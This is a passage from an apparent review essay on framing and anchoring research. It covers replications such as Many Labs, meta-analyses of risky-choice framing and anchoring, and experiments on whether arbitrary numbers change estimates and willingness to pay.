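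When Ruggeri and colleagues pooled the countries, 12 of the 13 comparisons between problems replicated. The framing comparison replicated in every country. Most effects were smaller than in 1979. The weakest was the reflection effect, in which people avoid risk when they stand to gain and seek it when they stand to lose. It appeared in 73% of the tests across countries. The square-root explanation of the disease problem relies on this reversal.

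Since everyone answered every problem, Ruggeri's team could also check how consistent each person was. On average, 47% of a person's pairs of answers fitted prospect theory but not expected utility theory, and the most common number of such pairs was five out of 13. So the typical participant broke the standard rules of rational choice on some problems and followed them on others, which means that people don't all go along with every frame they meet.

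### Which kinds of framing are weak?

The disease problem is an example of risky-choice framing, which describes a sure option and a gamble in terms of either gains or losses. Attribute framing puts a positive or negative label on a single feature, as when a butcher sells the same beef as 80% lean or 20% fat. Message framing, also called goal framing, is a form of persuasion. A clinic might tell patients what they could gain from a check-up or what they risk by missing it.

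Kühberger (2023), in *A systematic review of risky-choice framing effects*, considers risky-choice framing robust. Changing the details of the task alters the size of the effect but does not usually eliminate it. He has the impression that attribute framing is reliable too, though he knows of no meta-analysis that gives its average size. The attribute framing effect shrinks or vanishes when people can try the product, which suggests that the label matters most to people who have little other information. For message framing, he cites several meta-analyses that found very small and mostly non-significant effects.

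*In COVID-19 Health Messaging, Loss Framing Increases Anxiety with Little-to-No Concomitant Benefits* (Dorison et al., 2022) tested two wordings of health advice on 15,929 people in 84 countries. Some read that following the advice would protect them and others, and the rest read that ignoring it would endanger them and others. The threatening version made people more anxious but had little or no effect on what they intended to do, which policies they supported or whether they looked for more information. The study measured intentions rather than behaviour, but wording that barely changes intentions is unlikely to change behaviour much.

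Much of the research on "framing" studies changes in emphasis, which do not test invariance. A politician who calls welfare a humanitarian duty and one who calls it a drain on the budget draw attention to different consequences, and a voter can reasonably respond to both. Evidence that emphasis changes opinions therefore does not show that people lack stable preferences. Kühberger cites a count of 380 papers published between 1997 and 2007, in which about 60% studied this kind of emphasis and only about 20% compared equivalent descriptions.

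The available checks suggest that publication bias doesn't explain why risky-choice and attribute framing look so dependable. In *Valence framing effects on moral judgments*, McDonald and colleagues (2021) collected 146 experiments, with 49,564 participants, that stressed either the good or the bad side of a moral choice, such as lives saved or lives lost. The average d was 0.50 in experiments that gave each wording to a different group. The researchers found signs of publication bias, and correcting for it reduced the effect without eliminating it. Many Labs 1 published its results from every site, so its estimate of 0.60 needs no such correction.

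### Choosing one option or rejecting the other

Some famous effects of this kind have not held up. In 1993 the psychologist Eldar Shafir reported that people give inconsistent answers when some are asked which of two options to choose and others are asked which to reject. In his best-known problem, people sit on the jury in a custody case. One parent is average in every way. The other has striking strengths, such as a close relationship with the child, and striking weaknesses, such as a lot of travel for work. Of the people who had to award custody, 64% gave it to the second parent. Of those who had to deny custody, 55% denied it to that same parent. If people had a settled view of the parents, the two percentages would add up to 100, but they came to 119. Shafir proposed that people look for good points when choosing and bad points when rejecting, so an option with plenty of both is more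 likely to be chosen and also more likely to be rejected.

In Many Labs 2, 7,901 people answered the custody problem, and the percentages were 45.5 and 47.6. These add up to 93, so the small effect (d = −0.13) was in the opposite direction from the original finding. Shafir objected that the project had tested only one of his eight problems, that attitudes to parents had changed since the 1990s, and that the replicators had not varied the order in which the parents appeared.

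In *Accentuation and compatibility*, Chandrashekar, Weber and colleagues (2021) gave all eight of Shafir's problems to 1,026 Americans online. Two problems reproduced Shafir's result, two showed the opposite and four showed no clear effect. The average effect was −0.01, compared with 0.32 in the original, so Shafir's explanation does not hold as a general rule.

The way of asking still made a difference within individual problems. In one, 85% of people chose the more varied of two lotteries, but only 67% kept it when they had to give one up. In another, 9% voted for the more colourful of two political candidates, but 29% spared him when they had to vote against one. These gaps cancel out in the average because asking people to reject an option lowered the varied option's share in the first problem and raised it in the second.

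Chandrashekar and colleagues favour an explanation that the psychologist Douglas Wedell proposed in 1997: people feel a greater need to justify a choice than a rejection, so they give more weight to the differences between the options when choosing. The option that is better overall would therefore be favoured more often when people choose than when they reject. Their data fit this explanation well, but they would also fit simple carelessness. Suppose that a quarter of the people who had to reject an option misread the question and named the one they liked. The lottery's share would fall from 85% to about 68% and the candidate's would rise from 9% to about 30%, which is almost exactly what happened. In that case, people had stable preferences but some reported them wrongly. We can't tell from the experiment which explanation is right, but the difference matters a good deal to anyone trying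 to learn people's preferences from what they reject.

### What the options leave out

In the disease problem, the description of the sure programme mentions only the 200 people who live or only the 400 who die, while the description of the gamble gives both possible outcomes. In 2010, Kühberger and Carmen Tanner deleted one half or the other of the gamble's description to test whether this imbalance mattered.

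Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Risky choice framing with various problem descriptions*, repeated the experiment with 1,119 people in China. One of their four scenarios was about a disease that threatens 12 species of fish. In the standard version, a sure option saves four species, and a gamble offers a one-third chance that all 12 survive and a two-thirds chance that none do. A second version mentions only the one-third chance that all 12 survive, and a third mentions only the two-thirds chance that none do. In the loss wording, the second version mentions only the two-thirds chance that all 12 die, and the third mentions only the one-third chance that none die.

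| What the gamble's description includes | Took the gamble, gain wording | Took the gamble, loss wording | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both outcomes (standard) | 44% | 65% | 21 points |
| Only the chance that all survive, or that all die | 57% | 54% | −4 points |
| Only the chance that none survive, or that none die | 31% | 76% | 46 points |

The first deletion removes the framing effect and the second more than doubles it. Kühberger and Tanner had found the same pattern in America and Europe. This counts against prospect theory as a complete explanation, because the theory gives saving nobody a value of zero, so mentioning that possibility should make no difference.

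Zhou and colleagues prefer fuzzy-trace theory, which holds that people reduce numbers to a simple gist. In the standard gain wording, the sure option becomes "some will survive" and the gamble becomes "some will survive or none will", so the sure option looks better. If the wording doesn't mention that none may survive, both options reduce to "some will survive" and people have no reason to prefer either.

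In a further experiment, they varied how many children the gamble would protect on average. The sure option always protected the health of 10 sick children, and the gamble offered a 25% chance of protecting all the children in danger. With 32 children in danger, the gamble would protect eight on average, and with 48 it would protect 12. In the standard version, that improvement raised the share of people choosing the gamble from 44% to 50% under the gain wording and left it at 70% under the loss wording. Switching from the gain to the loss wording raised the share by 15 to 26 points. So changing the wording affected people's choices more than increasing the gamble's expected benefit by 50%. The scenario was imaginary, and people might pay more attention to the numbers if real children were at risk.

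### Do frames carry information?

Some critics think the effect is not an error. In everyday speech, "200 people will be saved" can mean "at least 200", just as someone who says she has two spare coats may have three. On that reading, the sure programme might save more than 200 people, so it is better than the gamble. If "400 people will die" means "at least 400", more than 400 might die under the sure programme, so it is worse. A consistent person who read the wordings this way would prefer the sure programme under the first and the gamble under the second.

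The deletions in Zhou's experiment fit this account about as well as they fit fuzzy-trace theory. When the description gives only the one-third chance that all the fish survive, readers can imagine that a few will survive otherwise, and the gamble's popularity rose from 44% to 57%. When it gives only the two-thirds chance that all die, readers can imagine that a few will still die otherwise, and the gamble became less popular. These results show that missing information matters, but they don't show why.

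Describing every outcome fixes the numbers, even for readers who take each one as a minimum. If at least 200 of 600 people live and at least 400 die, then exactly 200 live. DeKay and Dou (2024), in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Result Partly From Mismatched Option Descriptions*, therefore compared descriptions that gave only the good outcomes, only the bad ones or both. They wrote nine versions in each frame and paired every gain version with every loss version, for 81 comparisons. In the standard problem, the gain and loss wordings also differ in which outcomes they mention. Across all 81 pairs, the differences in what is mentioned balance out.

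DeKay and Dou found, in samples of 906 and 521 people, that what the descriptions mentioned explained much of the variation in choices. Some pairs of descriptions amplified the framing effect, and others eliminated or reversed it. But a considerable effect remained after these differences balanced out, although earlier studies had suggested it would disappear. DeKay (2026), in *Risky-Choice Framing Effects Persist When Option Descriptions are Matched and Complete*, repeated their experiment with 1,697 people who resembled the American population. The effect also persisted among the 477 who chose between completely described options.

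This is good evidence that the "at least 200" reading doesn't fully explain the framing effect. The reading may well explain a large part of the standard effect, because so much depends on which outcomes the description mentions. But the gist explanation explains many of the same results, and neither explains all of them. DeKay (2024) reported on a conference poster that versions of fuzzy-trace theory and a rival model all predicted people's choices well, but none completely explained the framing effect in any of three samples.

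Speakers can also hint at what they think through their choice of words. A surgeon who says that 90 of 100 patients survive an operation may be recommending it, and one who says that 10 of them die may be warning against it. A patient who notices this has real evidence about the surgeon's opinion. The psychologists Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie call this information leakage, because the choice between two equivalent descriptions reveals something that neither description states. Experimenters assign the wording at random, so in their studies it gives no such hint, but participants have no way of knowing that.

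Complete descriptions do not rule out this explanation. A speaker who says that 200 people will be saved and 400 will not still sounds more hopeful about the programme than one who says that 400 will die and 200 will not. Some of the framing effect that remained in DeKay's experiments could therefore be a response to tone. The explanation works best for attribute framing, where it explains why the label on the beef matters less to people who have tasted it. It is less convincing for Ruggeri's money gambles. Someone who has just imagined receiving 2,000 does not need the wording to judge whether losing 500 is bad, and she can work out the final sums by subtraction.

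According to query theory, people choose between two options by thinking of reasons for one and then reasons for the other, and the first set of reasons makes the second harder to bring to mind. On this account, a frame affects the choice by changing which option people consider first. *A meta-analysis of query theory, a psychological process account of framing effects* (2025) combined experiments that manipulated this order, including experiments on risky choices and on choices between smaller rewards now and larger ones later. Changing the order reduced the average effect of the frame from a d of 0.92 to 0.39.

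More than half of the effect in these experiments depended on the order in which people listed their reasons. We would expect this if people were working out their preference as they answered. If they were only taking information from the wording, the order should have made little difference. The remaining 0.39 could come from information in the wording, a reference point, or an order of thoughts that the manipulation only partly changed.

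## Does a number seen beforehand change people's estimates?

In the standard test of anchoring, as in the Danube question, people compare a quantity with a number, the anchor, and then estimate the quantity. Karen Jacowitz and Daniel Kahneman gave students at Berkeley 15 such tasks in 1995. When they asked only for the length of the Mississippi, the median answer was 800 miles. Students who first said whether it was longer or shorter than 70 miles gave a median of 300, and those who first considered 2,000 miles gave a median of 1,500. The river is about 2,300 miles long, so the high anchor made the answers more accurate. Whether an anchor makes estimates worse therefore depends on the true value.

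The first Many Labs project, which repeated the disease problem at 36 sites, also repeated four of these tasks.

| Question | Original median answers (low anchor, high anchor) | Replication's average answers (low anchor, high anchor) | Replication's d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babies born per day in the US | 1,000 and 40,000 | 3,200 and 26,700 | 2.42 |
| Height of Mount Everest (feet) | 8,000 and 42,550 | 11,800 and 34,500 | 2.23 |
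| Population of Chicago | 600,000 and 5.05 million | 1.03 million and 3.00 million | 1.79 |
| San Francisco to New York (miles) | 2,600 and 4,000 | 2,850 and 3,990 | 1.17 |

Klein and colleagues found a significant effect on every question in every sample. Their values of d range from 1.17 to 2.42, compared with the 0.93 they give for the original. Replications rarely find larger effects than the originals, and this comparison is misleading. The 1995 paper gave too little detail to calculate an effect for each question, so the 0.93 is an average over all 15, which Klein's team derived from correlations in a differently designed experiment. The table also shows that the gap between the two groups' answers was smaller in the replication on all four questions, so d was probably larger because the replication's answers were much less spread out.

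A change in the procedure would have reduced the spread of answers. The replicators told people something true, for example that Everest is lower than 45,500 feet, before asking for its height, instead of asking them to compare the height with that number. Nobody who believed the statement would answer 100,000 feet, and a few answers that extreme are enough to inflate a standard deviation. Even so, the answers were erratic enough that the team had to revise its planned analysis.

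Unlike an arbitrary number, a true bound is also useful information. Taken literally, "higher than 2,000 feet" rules out only low values, so it should never reduce a person's estimate, and "lower than 45,500 feet" should never raise one. But the people who read the first statement gave much lower answers than those who read the second. A natural explanation is that both groups expected the bound to be fairly close to the truth, because people who offer a hint normally choose a helpful one. The replication therefore shows that a hint can move estimates a long way, but it is poor evidence of how people respond to numbers they have no reason to trust.

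Röseler, Incerti and colleagues (2025), in *Falsifying the Insufficient Adjustment Model*, used three other questions from the 1995 list without giving a true bound. Their 368 participants saw an "example answer" from another participant and then estimated the height of the tallest redwood, the number of members of the United Nations or the top speed of a house cat. The differences between the high and low groups convert to a d of roughly 0.7 to 0.8 per question, close to the original average. It may still be sensible to take another participant's answer into account.

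### Fifty years of experiments

In *Fifty Years of Anchoring Effects*, a meta-analysis in *Management Science*, Schley and Weingarten combined 2,601 effects, about half of which compared a high anchor with a low one. The average effect size (g) was 0.825 (95% interval 0.765 to 0.884). They found extensive publication bias, but the average remained large after they corrected for it. According to an earlier version, *50 Years of Anchoring*, the corrections made only a small difference. By contrast, some of the same kinds of correction reduced the average effect of nudges almost to zero.

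Studies with open data support the same conclusion. Röseler, Weber and colleagues (2024), in *Measurements of Susceptibility to Anchoring are Unreliable*, analysed 41 studies, more than half of them unpublished, and found an average effect of about 0.70. They report no sign in their wider collection that published studies had larger effects than unpublished ones. So the typical anchoring effect is probably real and near 0.8.

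The average covers a great range, however. About 94% of the variation between the results in the meta-analysis reflects real differences between studies and only 6% sampling error. Schley and Weingarten found smaller effects, or none, in several conditions:

- The anchor was incidental, that is, merely present.
- The number came from a visibly random source.
- The number measured something else, as when people consider a ship's length and then estimate its weight.
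- The experimenter paid for accurate answers, or warned people or otherwise tried to protect them from the anchor.
- People knew whether the true value was above or below the anchor.

The claim that anchoring is irrational depends most on experiments with random numbers, because a random number gives people no information about the answer. In the best-known demonstration, from 1974, Tversky and Kahneman spun a wheel of fortune rigged to stop at 10 or 65 and asked what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The median answer was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among those who saw 65. If effects are typically smaller when the number is plainly random, the large average effect comes partly from experiments in which people could reasonably have taken the number as a clue.

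Comparisons between studies can mislead because experimenters who pay for accuracy may also ask different questions or recruit different people. *A Metastudy on Anchoring Effect Moderators*, a preregistered experiment by the same researchers with 1,968 people, tested many of these conditions more directly. Less informative anchors again had weaker effects, as did anchors that came with an attempt to protect people from them. Payment made little or no difference, and neither did knowing whether the true value was above or below the anchor. Where the experiment disagrees with the comparisons between studies, it deserves more weight, so there is little reason to expect payment to eliminate anchoring.

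The experiment also makes it hard to explain anchoring entirely as a sensible use of clues. Extreme anchors had larger effects than moderate ones, although an absurd number is usually a worse clue than a plausible one. Anchors also had more influence when people had to keep something else in mind while answering. People who thought they knew more about the subject moved less, which is consistent with almost any explanation of anchoring.

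### Numbers that are merely present

Some psychologists proposed that even incidental anchors, numbers that people merely happen to see, can change estimates. In 2008 Clayton Critcher and Thomas Gilovich asked 207 people to predict what share of a new phone's sales would be in the United States. The average answer was 58.1% when the phone was called the P97 and 51.9% when it was called the P17 (d = 0.30). In another of their studies, people thought a football player was more likely to make a tackle behind the line if his shirt had a higher number.

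Klein and colleagues repeated the phone study with 6,826 people in *Many Labs 2*. The average estimates were 49.9% for the P97 and 49.0% for the P17, a d of 0.04 (95% interval −0.01 to 0.09). Critcher and Gilovich had used paper because they worried that the digits on a keyboard might act as anchors, so the replication also used paper at 11 sites, with 1,112 people. At those sites, d was −0.01.

Shanks, Barbieri-Hermitte and Vadillo (2020) report three more attempts in *Do Incidental Environmental Anchors Bias Consumers’ Price Estimations?*. They tested, among other things, whether people would expect to spend more at a restaurant called Studio 97 than at one called Studio 17. They found no significant effect of incidental numbers, but the standard two-step task produced robust anchoring, so inattentive participants or insensitive measures are unlikely to explain the failures.

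In 2020 Kvarven, Strømland and Johannesson compared meta-analyses with large replications and found a corrected average effect of 0.40 in the published literature on incidental anchors, ten times the result in *Many Labs 2*. Schimmack suspected that the meta-analysis had coded some studies wrongly. In his blog post *Incidental Anchoring Bites the Dust*, he recoded the studies using the test on which each paper had based its claim. After recoding, smaller studies showed clearly larger effects than bigger ones, and the estimate for an infinitely large study was close to zero. About 73% of the results were significant, but the expected discovery rate estimated by z-curve was 6%, barely above the 5% that chance alone would produce.

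One of the stronger results came from auctions of 1,477 classic cars, where a car tended to sell for more when the previous one had sold for more (d of about 0.2). But bidders had just watched the previous sale and had some reason to think its price was relevant, whereas people have little reason to think that about a number on a football shirt.

Onuki, Honda and Ueda (2021) investigated what incidental anchors lack in *What Stimuli Are Necessary for Anchoring Effects to Occur?* In five experiments with 493 people, a number presented alone did not shift estimates. Phrases suggesting largeness or smallness shifted them only when paired with a number. Numbers flashed too briefly for people to notice have not reliably shifted estimates either. One team had reported that such numbers worked only under time pressure, while another had asked participants to take their time. Röseler and others later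 failed to reproduce the effect in two large, preregistered replications.

The evidence that incidental numbers have no appreciable effect on estimates is about as good as the evidence that the standard anchoring task produces a large effect. A number apparently changes an estimate only if the person thinks about it in connection with the question. This is evidence against the most alarming claim about anchoring, that page numbers, dates and product names constantly distort people's judgement.

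### Why do estimates move?

The oldest explanation is that people start from the anchor, adjust it and stop too soon. If someone thinks the Danube is between 2,000 and 3,500 kilometres long, she might start at 5,000 and work down to the first figure she finds plausible, which is 3,500. If she started at 500 and worked up, she would stop at 2,000. Her answers would differ by 1,500 kilometres even though her knowledge of the river was the same.

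Nicholas Epley and Thomas Gilovich, who developed this account, at first applied it only to starting points that people supply themselves. For example, someone asked for the freezing point of vodka may start from that of water and adjust downward. In *Are adjustments insufficient?* (2004), they argued that people do not adjust from numbers an experimenter gives them. Simmons, LeBoeuf and Nelson were among the later researchers who dropped this distinction, in *The Effect of Accuracy Motivation on Anchoring and Adjustment* (2010).

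If adjustment takes time, people in a hurry should stay closer to the anchor. Röseler and colleagues express this as a simple model, in which a person makes jumps of equal size with a pause after each:

distance moved = (number of pauses completed so far) × (size of each jump)

A person's estimate stops moving away from the anchor once she has finished adjusting it. Someone who starts at 5,000 kilometres and moves down 400 every two seconds reaches 4,200 after four seconds and 3,400 after eight. The anchor should therefore have a stronger effect if she has to answer after four seconds.

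Four preregistered studies with 898 people tested this prediction. In the first, 180 people estimated the lengths of rivers, and half of the people had a two-minute limit for the whole task. With the limit, estimates averaged 1,629 kilometres higher for rivers with high anchors than for equally long rivers with low anchors. Without it, the gap was 1,507 kilometres. The two gaps did not differ significantly (d = 0.09, 95% interval −0.20 to 0.38). In the study that used redwoods and house cats, a seven-second limit cut the average response time from 9.9 seconds to 4.2, but anchoring was no stronger.

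The other two studies are weaker evidence against adjustment, because anchoring did not occur in them. In one, people marked the distance between two cities on a line, and a higher anchor led to lower estimates. In the other, 60 people saw a grid of letters for two seconds and chose between two possible counts of the letter b, one of which was closer to a hint. The hint made no significant difference. These results could matter for AI systems that learn from people, because the people who train them more often pick one of two answers or mark a scale than type a number. But a small study of letter counting is weak evidence that such judgements are free of anchoring.

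Röseler and colleagues conclude that the current version of the adjustment model is wrong. They suggest that people may move away from the anchor and then partly back, so extra time would not necessarily take them further from it. Calling the model "falsified" seems too strong, though. The river study could have missed a modest effect, and the study with the seven-second limit excluded 52 people who answered too slowly, some of whom might still have been adjusting. Adjustment might also take less than a second.

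Evidence on mental effort is divided as well. FORRT's *The Anchoring-and-Adjustment Heuristic*, an entry in an online catalogue of replications, lists one failed attempt to reproduce Epley and Gilovich's results and another with mixed results. Neither found that warning people about anchoring changed how far they adjusted, and the second found no effect when people were given something else to remember. But in the metastudy, a second mental task strengthened anchoring, and the researchers thought their results fitted adjustment fairly well. The results also fitted a noise account, in which an anchor has more influence when a person's own idea of the answer is vague.

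Another explanation, selective accessibility, is that considering an anchor brings to mind facts that fit it, and these are still fresh when people make their estimates. Someone who considers whether the Danube is 5,000 kilometres long may think of the many countries it crosses, while someone who considers 500 may think of how small Europe is. Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack proposed this in the 1990s, and for years it was the leading explanation of how anchors supplied by experimenters work. But Harris, Blower and colleagues (2019), in *Failures to replicate a key result of the selective accessibility theory*, could not reproduce one of its main pieces of evidence. Štěpán Bahník later reported that considering an anchor does not bring matching examples to mind. The metastudy's results also fitted selective accessibility less well than adjustment, so selective accessibility is now the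 weakest of the three explanations.

Shane Frederick and Daniel Mochon proposed instead that an anchor changes how people use the scale. After someone has thought about 5,000 kilometres, 3,000 seems a modest length, so if she thinks the Danube is fairly long, she may now say 3,500, even though her idea of the river hasn't changed. This scale distortion would explain why an anchor in metres has little effect on an estimate in tonnes. Bahník has reported anchoring in a setting without scale distortion, so scale distortion cannot be the whole explanation.

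If scale distortion does contribute, part of the anchoring effect is a change in people's language rather than their beliefs. Two people who give different lengths for the Danube might still agree on whether it is longer than the Rhine. Selective recall would change the belief itself, while adjustment would leave the range of answers a person finds plausible intact but change which one they report. All three accounts predict that estimates move towards the anchor, so we cannot determine which is right from the size of the average effect.

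### Are some people more easily anchored than others?

The average effect is large, but studies disagree about who is most affected. Psychologists have linked susceptibility to intelligence, narcissism and other traits, with contradictory results. Röseler and colleagues suspected that the measurements were at fault, so they used their open data from 9,825 people to check whether someone who stays close to the anchor on one question also does so on others.

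One of their four measures divides the distance a person moved from the anchor by the distance from the anchor to the truth, so repeating the anchor scores 0 and answering correctly scores 1. The Danube is about 2,850 kilometres long, so someone who starts from 5,000 and answers 3,500 has moved 1,500 of the 2,150 kilometres and scores 0.70. Across all the studies and measures, the average correlation between people's scores on two questions was about 0.13. If each score combines a lasting trait with influences specific to that question and moment, the trait accounts for only about 13% of the variation in scores.

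A longer test would help in principle. With a correlation of 0.13, the six questions in a typical study give a total score with a reliability of about 0.46, and it would take about 16 questions to reach 0.7, a common minimum. But Röseler's team found that the studies with more consistent scores were mostly measuring something other than how easily people are anchored. If all the anchors are too high, for example, someone who tends to guess large numbers will consistently look easily anchored, even if she ignores the anchors.

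*Individual Differences in Anchoring Effect*, by Teovanović, used a modified procedure in which people estimate a quantity, see an anchor and then estimate again. Such tasks give more reliable scores. Röseler and colleagues object that a person's first estimate then acts as a second anchor, so the score measures how much weight the person gives to an outside number compared with their own. That weighting may well be a stable trait, but it is closer to willingness to take advice than to susceptibility to anchoring.

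Anchoring can have a large average effect even when individual scores are unreliable. If an anchor moved everyone's estimate by exactly 500 kilometres, the average effect would be large, but there would be no differences between people to measure. The scores would also be unreliable if people differed a lot on each question but different people moved furthest each time, perhaps because one person knows about rivers and another about cats. The data do not show which explanation is closer to the truth. With a comparison group that saw no anchor, an analyst can estimate how far an anchor moved a group's average and correct for it, but she cannot reliably tell whose answers need the most correction.

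## Does a number seen beforehand change what people will pay?

If an arbitrary number changes what a person would pay for a bottle of wine without changing what she believes about the wine, she can't have had a settled amount in mind. Prices are therefore a more direct test of constructed preference than estimates of fact, such as the height of Everest, which have a correct answer she could look up. They are also harder to test, because a number that resembles a price may change her beliefs about the product.

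*Coherent Arbitrariness* (Ariely, Loewenstein and Prelec, 2003) reported six experiments that tried to avoid this problem. In the first, 55 business students at MIT saw six products with an average retail price of about $70. Each student turned the last two digits of their social security number into a dollar price, said whether they would buy each product at that price, and then stated the most they would pay for it.

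Some of these answers led to real purchases. When a student's answer counted, the experimenters drew a price at random, and she bought the product at that price if her stated maximum was at least as high. She did best by stating her true maximum, because her answer affected whether she bought the product but not the price she paid. Most of the later experiments used the same procedure or an equivalent one for selling.

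| Product | Average offer, lowest fifth of digits | Average offer, highest fifth | Ratio | Correlation of digits and offers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cordless trackball | $8.64 | $26.18 | 3.0 | 0.42 |
| Cordless keyboard | $16.09 | $55.64 | 3.5 | 0.52 |
| Average wine | $8.64 | $27.91 | 3.2 | 0.33 |
| Rare wine | $11.73 | $37.55 | 3.2 | 0.33 |
| Design book | $12.82 | $30.00 | 2.3 | 0.32 |
| Belgian chocolates | $9.55 | $20.64 | 2.2 | 0.42 |

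Each fifth contains only about 11 students, so the ratios are rough. Splitting the class into halves by their digits uses everyone's answers, and the half with higher digits offered 57% to 107% more than the other half. Yet more than 95% of students valued the keyboard above the trackball, and a similar majority valued the rare wine above the average one.

Ariely and his co-authors call this combination coherent arbitrariness. A person's first price in an unfamiliar situation is largely arbitrary, but her later prices are sensible relative to the first. They suggest that she starts with a range of acceptable prices, perhaps $5 to $30 for the average wine and $10 to $50 for the rare one. If her digits are 25, she might or might not agree to pay $25 for the average bottle. If she agrees, that price becomes a precedent, and she has to price the rare bottle higher. Someone who saw only her prices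 would wrongly conclude that she had known all along what each wine was worth to her.

### Paying people to listen to a noise

The students had not tasted the wine, so they may have been unsure about the product rather than about their own tastes. The remaining experiments used unpleasant experiences that people could sample first. In one, 132 people at MIT heard 30 seconds of a high-pitched scream through headphones. Some then considered whether they would listen again for 10 cents, others considered 50 cents, and a third group saw no price. Everyone then stated the lowest payment they would accept for 10, 30 and 60 seconds of the noise, three times for each length.

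People who had considered 50 cents asked for 60 cents on average, compared with 40 cents for those who had considered 10 cents and 44 cents for those who had seen no price. Across the groups, the average was 28 cents for the shortest noise, 49 for the middle one and 66 for the longest. The gap between the groups did not shrink significantly over the nine rounds, although under the discovered preference view, practice should have brought people closer to their real valuation.

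Raising the stakes made no obvious difference. When 90 students priced noises ten times as long after considering an amount based on their social security number, those with high digits asked for $5.76 on average and those with low digits for $3.55. Competition did not remove the effect either. In another experiment, 53 students bid against each other in groups of six to eight, and the three lowest bidders heard the noise and received the fourth-lowest bid. They earned an average of 59 cents per noise in groups that had first considered $1, and 8 cents in groups that had first considered 10 cents. Bids became more alike within each group, much as prices did in Tufano's vinegar markets, but the $1 groups and the 10-cent groups did not converge.

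A further experiment tested whether people treated the numbers as information. Forty-four students priced three different noises, considering a new amount before each one, either 10, 50 and then 90 cents or the reverse. For the third noise, students who had started at 10 cents and just considered 90 asked for 45 cents, while those who had started at 90 and just considered 10 asked for 63. If they had taken each number as a clue to the value of the next noise, the first number should not have influenced them so much more than the last.

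### What happened when others tried it

Fudenberg, Levine and Maniadis, in *On the Robustness of Anchoring Effects in WTP and WTA Experiments* (2012), repeated the first experiment in a laboratory at UCLA instead of a classroom. Their students generated a random number on a computer instead of using their social security digits, then priced keyboards, chocolates and similar goods. The correlation between the number and the price averaged 0.39 over the six products in the original experiment, but 0.01 among 79 UCLA students who stated selling prices. It averaged 0.06 among another 79 who stated selling prices without being told why honest answers were best, and 0.03 among 108 who priced simple lotteries, such as a 50% chance of winning $100.

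The original students had stated buying prices, so Fudenberg's team also asked 78 people for buying prices. The fifth of participants with the lowest numbers offered $30.70 for the keyboard, and the fifth with the highest offered $28.31. With samples of this size, the margin of error on a correlation for one product is about 0.22 either way, so the results are consistent with a small effect but not with one as large as the original keyboard result. Fudenberg and colleagues think there is a small effect, because in their first experiment the highest fifth asked for more than the lowest fifth for all six products. But the same people priced all six, so a few students who ask high prices for everything could have produced that pattern.

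Maniadis, Tufano and List repeated the noise experiment in 2014 with 116 people. The higher number raised asking prices by about 29%, compared with 50% in the original, but the increase was not statistically significant. The effect size (Hedges' g) was 0.22, and with so few people, the true effect could plausibly be anywhere from slightly negative to about 0.6. Tufano's earlier vinegar experiment also asked people to consider arbitrary prices first, and these hardly changed their asking prices (g = 0.06).

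Bergman and colleagues did find an effect when they used the original design with 116 people in 2010. Those with high numbers offered 43% more than those with low numbers, compared with an average of 71% more in the original. In 2004, Simonson and Drolet had also reported that social security digits moderately affected buying prices, but not selling prices.

Market experience might make people harder to anchor. At a booth at sportscard shows in Virginia, Alevy, Landry and List (2008), in *Anchors Away*, gave each of 187 participants, about two fifths of them professional dealers, either an unopened pack of cards or a large jar of peanuts. Participants formed a price under $10 from three digits of their social security number, considered selling the item at that price, and then stated the lowest price they would accept. Those with high digits asked for $4.41 on average and those with low digits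 for $4.17, but the difference was not significant. Dealers showed no sign of anchoring on either product. Ordinary visitors showed it only for the peanuts, where the effect was marginal (p = 0.09) even after the researchers dropped people who had contradicted themselves.

The published version of *Field Experiments on the Anchoring of Economic Valuations* (Alevy, Landry and List, 2015) concludes that some consumers can be anchored in novel situations but that experienced traders show no such effect. The evidence for that contrast is weak. If the digits affected nobody, at least one of the four combinations of people and products would still produce a p-value of 0.09 or lower about a third of the time. The study provides stronger evidence that the digits had little effect on anyone than that experience protects people from anchoring. In a second experiment, participants learned about earlier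 prices and then bargained with one another. The information affected the first few trades, but prices then approached the level at which supply equalled demand.

The most informative single test was a preregistered experiment with 316 students at the University of Amsterdam. Students rolled a ten-sided die twice to get a price between €0 and €9.90, said whether they would sell a bottle of wine for that amount, and then stated the lowest price they would accept. Those with high rolls asked for €6.07 and those with low rolls for €5.79. The difference is a g of 0.09, with a margin of error of about 0.22, so the true effect could be zero or modest but is very unlikely to be large.

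The same students then traded the wine in markets of two or eight people and priced it again. Their prices moved towards those of the other people in their market, and the average gap between a student's price and the group's average fell from €2.06 to €1.64. So other people's bids changed the students' valuations, although a die roll had not.

### Does the number have to look like a clue?

The Amsterdam economists suggested that a number changes what people will pay only if they take it for information. They collected experiments in which people's valuations had real consequences, and sorted them by how clearly the experimenters had explained where the number came from. When the number was transparently random, the average effect was close to zero. When people could have taken it for a hint, the effect was sizeable. Experiments that use social security digits belong in the second group.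 Fudenberg's team cite an earlier experiment in which a third of the participants thought their own digits were informative, and another in which 57% thought the experimenter wanted the number to influence them.

This would explain why the effect is so much weaker with dice than with social security numbers. However, all the results with transparently random numbers came from two papers, the UCLA one and the Amsterdam one, which also differed from the rest in other ways. Those differences, rather than how the number was explained, may have made the effect weaker.

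### The average of 53 studies

*Anchoring in Economics* (Li, Maniadis and Sedikides, 2020) combined 53 studies from 24 articles on buying and selling prices. The average correlation between the number people saw beforehand and the price they gave was 0.27 (95% interval 0.19 to 0.34), well below the 0.39 in the original product experiment. By the usual conversion, 0.27 is a d of about 0.55, compared with about 0.8 for anchoring in general. Reported effects fell sharply over time; a 1998 study of what people would pay for an environmental good had found a correlation above 0.8.

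The results differed far more than chance would explain. If the true correlations follow a bell curve, the estimates of Li and colleagues imply that 95% of them lie between about −0.2 and 0.65. Part of the variation depends on the kind of number and the setting:

| Type of study | Average correlation | Number of studies |
|---|---|---|
| Random number | 0.21 | 23 |
| Number given without explanation | 0.28 | 20 |
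| Number with some relevance to the product | 0.42 | 10 |
| Laboratory | 0.20 | 21 |
| Classroom | 0.31 | 17 |
| Field | 0.31 | 15 |

Relevant numbers still had stronger effects than random ones when Li's team adjusted for the studies' other features. The difference between settings was less consistent. Paying people according to their answers made no discernible difference after the same adjustment, which agrees with the results for estimates of fact.

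Li's team counted social security digits as random, which may explain why their figure of 0.21 for random numbers seems to conflict with the Amsterdam and UCLA results. The figure is probably too high, because small studies with small effects seem to be missing from the literature. However, Egger's test for this was not significant, and the team did not calculate a bias-corrected estimate.

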